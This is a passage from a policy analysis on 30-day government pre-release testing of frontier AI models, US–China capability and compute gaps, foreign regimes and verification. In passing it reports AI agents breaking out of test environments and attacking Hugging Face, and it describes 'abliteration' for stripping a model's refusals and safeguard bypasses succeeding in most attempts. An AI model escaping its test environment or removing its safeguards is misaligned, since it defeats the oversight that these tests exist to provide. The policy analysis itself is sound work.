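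News stories often give the gap as a percentage, which can make it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6% performance gap in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

The center's results show how much such a figure depends on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The science test is too easy to separate the best models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns for a similar reason against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

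Two reasonable measures of the American lead can give very different results, as they did for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of attacks on browser software, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi on none.

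The lead may also be changing. In April the center said the lead was widening, though The Decoder suspected the center had a political agenda. AISI then measured a narrower gap in hacking than the six to ten months it had found through most of 2025. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as American chip controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on their developers.

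All these estimates measure how long ago the leader had an ability that the follower has now, but the race depends on how long the follower will need to match what the leader has today. For example, *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 passed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. It also notes that the first model to pass a threshold may have been lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, that luck can exaggerate the lead.

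Four to eight months is still a reasonable estimate of the US lead in models the public can use. A 30-day delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

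Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Worldwide additions of computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach America's present level in a little over two years. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

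Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by using their chips more efficiently, and perhaps partly by copying. Their shortage of chips could hurt them more as training runs get bigger and more customers want to use the models.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A decision like that could affect the US lead for years, so a government willing to make it should find it hard to argue that 30 days of testing would give up too much of that lead.

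Huawei's chips are also becoming more useful. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that they already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering customers' questions demands less of a chip than training a frontier model, but using Huawei's chips for it frees a company's better chips for training.

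### What exactly has to wait?

Suppose a developer releases four models a year and the government holds each one for a 30-day review. Customers get each model 30 days late, which adds up to 120 model-days of lost availability a year. The developer loses no training time if it keeps working on the next model during the review.

Every model arrives 30 days later than it would have, so the four delays together leave customers at most 30 days behind where they would have been, not 120. If America's lead in publicly available models was six months, it would fall to five and stay there, though its lead in research might not change.

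A wait before internal use would slow the research itself. Suppose each new model lets the staff work x times as fast as the last one. During a 30-day wait, they do work with the old model that would have taken 30/x days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 30 × (1 − 1/x) days.

| Effect of each new model on research speed | Lost per release | Lost in a year with four releases |
|---|---|---|
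| 10% faster | 3 days | 11 days |
| 50% faster | 10 days | 40 days |
| Twice as fast | 15 days | 60 days |

These are losses of research time, so they could slow the next model too. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes that the whole staff would have switched to the new model on its first day.

Each halt to training could delay a company by up to the full 30 days if it had nothing else useful to do, but it could use the time to run smaller experiments, improve its data or prepare the next run. None of the main bills before Congress would require routine halts, although some would let the government stop development in an emergency.

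### Revenue, feedback and defenders

Delaying only a model's public release would still cost a developer revenue. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Customers would keep paying for the old model during a review, so the company would lose only the extra revenue from the new one. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost about $540 million. Four such delays a year would cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly 3% of annual revenue.

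A company growing this fast could probably absorb that, and its American competitors would have to wait too. But Chinese companies could win customers during the delay. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, so some customers might switch to it if the American alternative was late.

Developers also learn from users, who find faults and uses that no tester thought of. A limited release to known customers during the review would preserve some of this feedback.

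Delays could be more dangerous for people who defend computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that defenders in Anthropic's early-access program used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By August, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks by itself. That gave defenders a head start of about four months, and a 30-day wait at the beginning would have used up a quarter of it.

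Attackers don't need much money to use such models either. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that the government restricted defenders' access to Mythos just as powerful open-weight models became available to attackers. The dates support him, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter took Mythos 5 offline. But his complaint is an argument for giving trusted defenders access during the tests, which a law could allow without releasing the model to everyone else.

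### Anthropic's own delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and it continued its smaller-scale research.

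The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). In its model, the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay. The effect was presumably this small partly because research continued, and Anthropic's competitors didn't stop either. The effect could be much bigger if every American developer stopped large training runs for six weeks.

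A small effect is good news for anyone worried about the race, but it also means that waiting alone does little for safety. The benefit has to come from the problems that testers find and developers fix in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If each model made that research 10% faster, the wait would set it back about 1.3 days per model, according to the formula above. Even if each model doubled the speed, the wait would set the research back seven days per model.

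Anthropic has gone further by pausing public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause has no fixed end, so it could last longer than a 30-day government review. The company made these decisions from a strong position, since its Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record on Epoch AI's general index. A company in fourth place might find such delays much harder to accept.

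The 18 days of export controls in June provide less clear evidence. They cut off paying customers and, for two weeks, kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models. Yet five months later the company had the highest score on Epoch's index. The controls may have slowed its research, but evidently not enough to make it fall behind.

### Copying, theft and trust

Delaying an American model's release can also delay rivals that copy some of its abilities through distillation. The Decoder reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. A company can't distill a model until it has access to it, so a 30-day wait for the American model may also delay a Chinese copy.

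Theft of a model's parameters would be far worse than a short delay for testing, because it could erase a lead of months in a day. Suppose the lead is 180 days, and a review that includes a security inspection delays research by three days. On average, the review would save more of the lead than it used up if the inspection reduced the chance of theft by more than 3/180, or about 1.7 percentage points. The thief would still need enough computing power to use the model widely.

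Independent evidence of safety might also help American models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But there is little direct evidence that government tests would increase sales, and June's shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to worry about relying on American models.

Chinese developers sometimes wait too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. If an American competitor waited 30 days, it would lose a net 16 days on that release. Z.ai's wait doesn't seem to have achieved much, since Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

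### Costs for small developers

Running the tests is cheap compared with training a frontier model. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 per attempt. At that price, running 40 hacking tasks ten times each would cost $400,000. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than four minutes. For a start-up with annual revenue of $5 million, it is 8% of a year's revenue, not counting the salaries of staff who prepare the model, answer questions and fix problems.

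Congress could exempt small companies whose models fall below a set level of capability, and it could also have the government pay for the tests. At $400,000 each, 20 reviews a year would cost $8 million for the hacking tests alone, which is most of the center's regular $10 million appropriation. The center would therefore need a bigger budget if the government paid, but that budget would still be tiny compared with what the companies spend.

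Small companies that build products on other developers' models would have no tests to run, but they would get each new model a month late. The delay could hurt a start-up that needed a particular new ability, though it wouldn't put the company behind its American competitors, because they would have to wait too.

### When would testing become expensive?

A 30-day review would be much harder to justify if the United States led by only six weeks, because the review could use up most of the country's advantage in publicly available models. The lead could shrink that much in one field before others. A country might be eight months ahead in software engineering and barely ahead in drug design, so officials would need to estimate the lead separately for each of the abilities that matter most to national security.

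Reviews without a firm deadline could do harm even with a longer lead. If every request for more evidence restarted the review period, as it did with thalidomide, a 30-day review could last for months. A 12-month review, the median for a standard new drug, would be longer than every estimate of the lead given here. A company also can't plan a launch, rent the right amount of computing power or promise customers a date if it doesn't know when the review will end.

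Testing could lose the United States the most ground if AI speeds up its own development. If each new model made research ten times as fast, a developer that waited 30 days before using one internally would lose 27 days of progress at the new speed, and a rival with a similar model could pull far ahead in that time. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its "High" threshold for improving AI, so it did not think that model was close to such a speed-up. But a model that could speed up research this much would also most need testing before anyone used it. Congress could limit the loss by keeping the wait before internal use short, perhaps 14 days like Anthropic's, and by letting staff use the model for supervised safety research during testing.

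## Can testing work if rival countries and companies do not take part?

An American testing law would deal with much of the danger even if no other country joined in, because most frontier developers are American and foreign ones would have to obey it to sell in the United States. It could do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. China and the European Union already regulate AI, though China mostly tests for banned content. As of 6 December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about testing frontier models, but no treaty required such testing.

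### What an American law could reach

Congress could apply the same rule to every company that sells a frontier model to Americans, wherever the company is based. Swiss drugmakers already need FDA approval to sell their drugs in the United States, just as American ones do. A developer that moved abroad to avoid the tests would still have to take them or give up its American customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could probably do the same to a Chinese company's chatbot if the company ignored the rule.

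Open-weight models are much harder to control. Congress could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested Chinese model and make American websites remove it, although a ban on publishing the weights might violate the First Amendment. Most businesses would obey, but a criminal could still download the model from a Chinese site and run it on rented computers.

Anyone who has the parameters can also remove a model's refusals. One technique, called "abliteration", finds the internal signal linked to refusing and deletes it. Because an open-weight model's safeguards may be removed within a day, testers should judge it mainly by what it can do. They can test it without the developer's permission, as the US government's testing center has already done with several Chinese models. But if the developer doesn't cooperate, they have to wait until the parameters are public, when it is too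 late to stop anyone from using them.

Tests of American models can give some warning of what rival models may soon be able to do. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, wrote that China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). If American testers find a dangerous new hacking ability, banks and utilities have perhaps a few months to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same, even if the American model is blocked.

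An American body could do more about accidents. It could inspect the companies whose agents have already broken out of test environments, and the United States has far more of the world's AI computing power than China. But a Chinese developer could still lose control of a model, and American inspectors would have no right to enter its offices.

### China tests mostly for banned content

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can run their own tests before the national office completes the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

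A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that concern the regulator, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so it can't pass by refusing every political question. A national standard with a similar approach replaced this one in November 2025.

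A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. Censors might accept that, but it would not stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen. The 2024 standard mentions AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it contains no specific test for any of these.

Early Chinese applicants often waited months under the filing rule, which weakens the claim that only American companies would ever have to wait for officials. But the rule covers services offered to the public in China. A developer can use a model internally without filing, and the rule is not designed to stop it from publishing the model's parameters for the rest of the world.

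### The EU can order a model off the market

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Its strictest rules are for the most capable models, which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the parameters and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which most of the leading American developers signed and Meta rejected, names four risks to examine:

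- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies that follow the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, but they don't have to wait for approval.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with $65 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be nearly $2 billion, more than five times the maximum for a year-long violation under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

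Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first companies to face these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. Both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, European law has the same gap as an American law that applies only from public release.

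| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those that companies choose to submit | General-purpose models sold in Europe, with extra rules for the most capable | Public services that could influence opinion |
| What are the main risks? | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Those risks, plus radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and manipulation | Banned content |
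| Must anyone test before launch? | No | Yes, the company | Yes, the company, and officials may test too |
| Can officials stop a release? | Only with emergency tools of doubtful legality | Yes, they can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, by refusing to complete the filing |

American developers already prepare much of the evidence that a US testing authority would want. Congress could save time by letting them submit the same reports to the US and the EU. But it shouldn't leave testing to the EU, because a company can avoid European inspectors to some extent by keeping a model out of Europe, and American inspectors would be much closer to the company's offices, staff and computers.

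### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Government testers from several countries have worked together since November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes. The members, which include Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, have tried out tests together to see whether they get the same results. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can help a small country use a good test but has no power to make a developer submit a model for testing.

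On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signers were six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

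The developers' most useful promise was to build ways to shut down models under their control in an emergency, "including during training and internal use", which covers the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signers also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive. But developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

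The word "verification" seems to have been added late. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add "verification" to that list. None of the three specifies who would verify what.

Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four principles: people would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20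 meets in Miami in December. Those standards could be more useful than the principles, because a government can't check a company against a phrase like "a force for good".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

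The United States and China held talks on AI in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the two governments' first AI dialogue, although officials had also met in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

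The White House announced that the United States and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement on the deal, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That remark, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is the closest the talks have come to discussing a testing authority. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

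Afterwards Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

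These talks could help in an emergency. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an act of war. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two governments start talking regularly before they need to. But a phone line would not let either country check whether the other is testing its models.

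### How would anyone check?

If the two countries agreed to test every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, inspectors would first have to find the training runs. An Nvidia H100, an older but still common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a run at that threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A company that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 of these chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would use around 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes.

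A data center that size is hard to hide from satellites and from anyone watching the electricity supply. But the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Inspectors would need records from the chips or the network, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered them. A company could also split a training run among several sites, or use newer chips that need less power.

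Next, inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company used. They could record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, which changes if anyone alters even one number. But developers often retrain their models, which would also change the fingerprint. Neither country would want the other's inspectors near its companies' parameters, because the inspectors might be spies.

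Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can solve some of these problems, though the solutions may not last. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. Each also used its own satellites to check what the other reported. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

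Unlike a missile silo, an AI model can be copied and sent to another country over the internet. AI chips are more comparable to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, hard to make and needed in large amounts. International inspectors have checked stocks of nuclear material for decades, but they missed Iraq's secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who visited only declared data centers could likewise miss secret ones.

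The 1963 nuclear test ban may be the best model for an AI agreement. American and Soviet scientists met in 1958 to work out how to detect tests. Their governments never agreed on enough inspections to police underground explosions, so the treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which were easier to detect. An AI agreement could start with what each side can check, such as the number of chips in very large data centers, and leave companies' internal use of their models for later.

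### Agreements between companies

Companies might move faster than governments. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

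OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by "perplexity", which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the correct next words, its perplexity is exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N). A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. If it always gives the correct word a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, so lower scores are better.

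Perplexity is easy to measure and gives one number for every model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

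Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but it could still serve as a warning sign alongside direct tests of hacking or biology skills. A company close to a limit would have a reason to report a favorable score, so someone would have to check the scores, and a government testing office could do this.

Competition law is another obstacle. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs may struggle to win on public statements alone, because courts normally want evidence that competitors made a deal. A signed agreement to delay new models would provide that evidence.

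Such an agreement might break competition law even if the companies meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court held that the law did not allow the defense that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument.

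Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. An exemption would let developers share alarming test results and agree on a response within days. It could also give them cover to delay products or hinder smaller rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already get similar guidance by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it intends to challenge it, though the department's answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

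A testing statute would avoid much of this risk. If Congress made every frontier developer wait 30 days, Anthropic and OpenAI would be obeying the law, and neither would need a promise from the other. They could lobby for the statute together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. They would still break the law if they used meetings with regulators to fix prices or divide up customers.

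### Should tests wait for a treaty?

Some opponents would accept testing only if China did it too. They have a point about bargaining, since a country that has already restrained itself has less to offer in exchange. A treaty would also cover dangers that American law can't, such as an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

But the United States would probably have a better chance of getting that treaty if it set up a testing authority first. Negotiators need people who know which tests work and how companies cheat on them, and a testing authority would train those people. American officials would also need legal power to enter American data centers before they could offer Chinese inspectors a visit. Even the Paris Call relies on safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so it depends on countries having such authorities.

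One encouraging precedent is the American ban in 1978 on most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Nine years later the United States joined other countries in the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The American ban didn't cause the treaty by itself, and manufacturers were developing substitutes they could sell. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more powerful model, so other countries might not follow an American testing law as readily.

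A short test is worth doing even if China never signs an agreement. The case for waiting for China is much stronger when the proposal is to stop development, because the United States could lose its lead if it stopped and China didn't.
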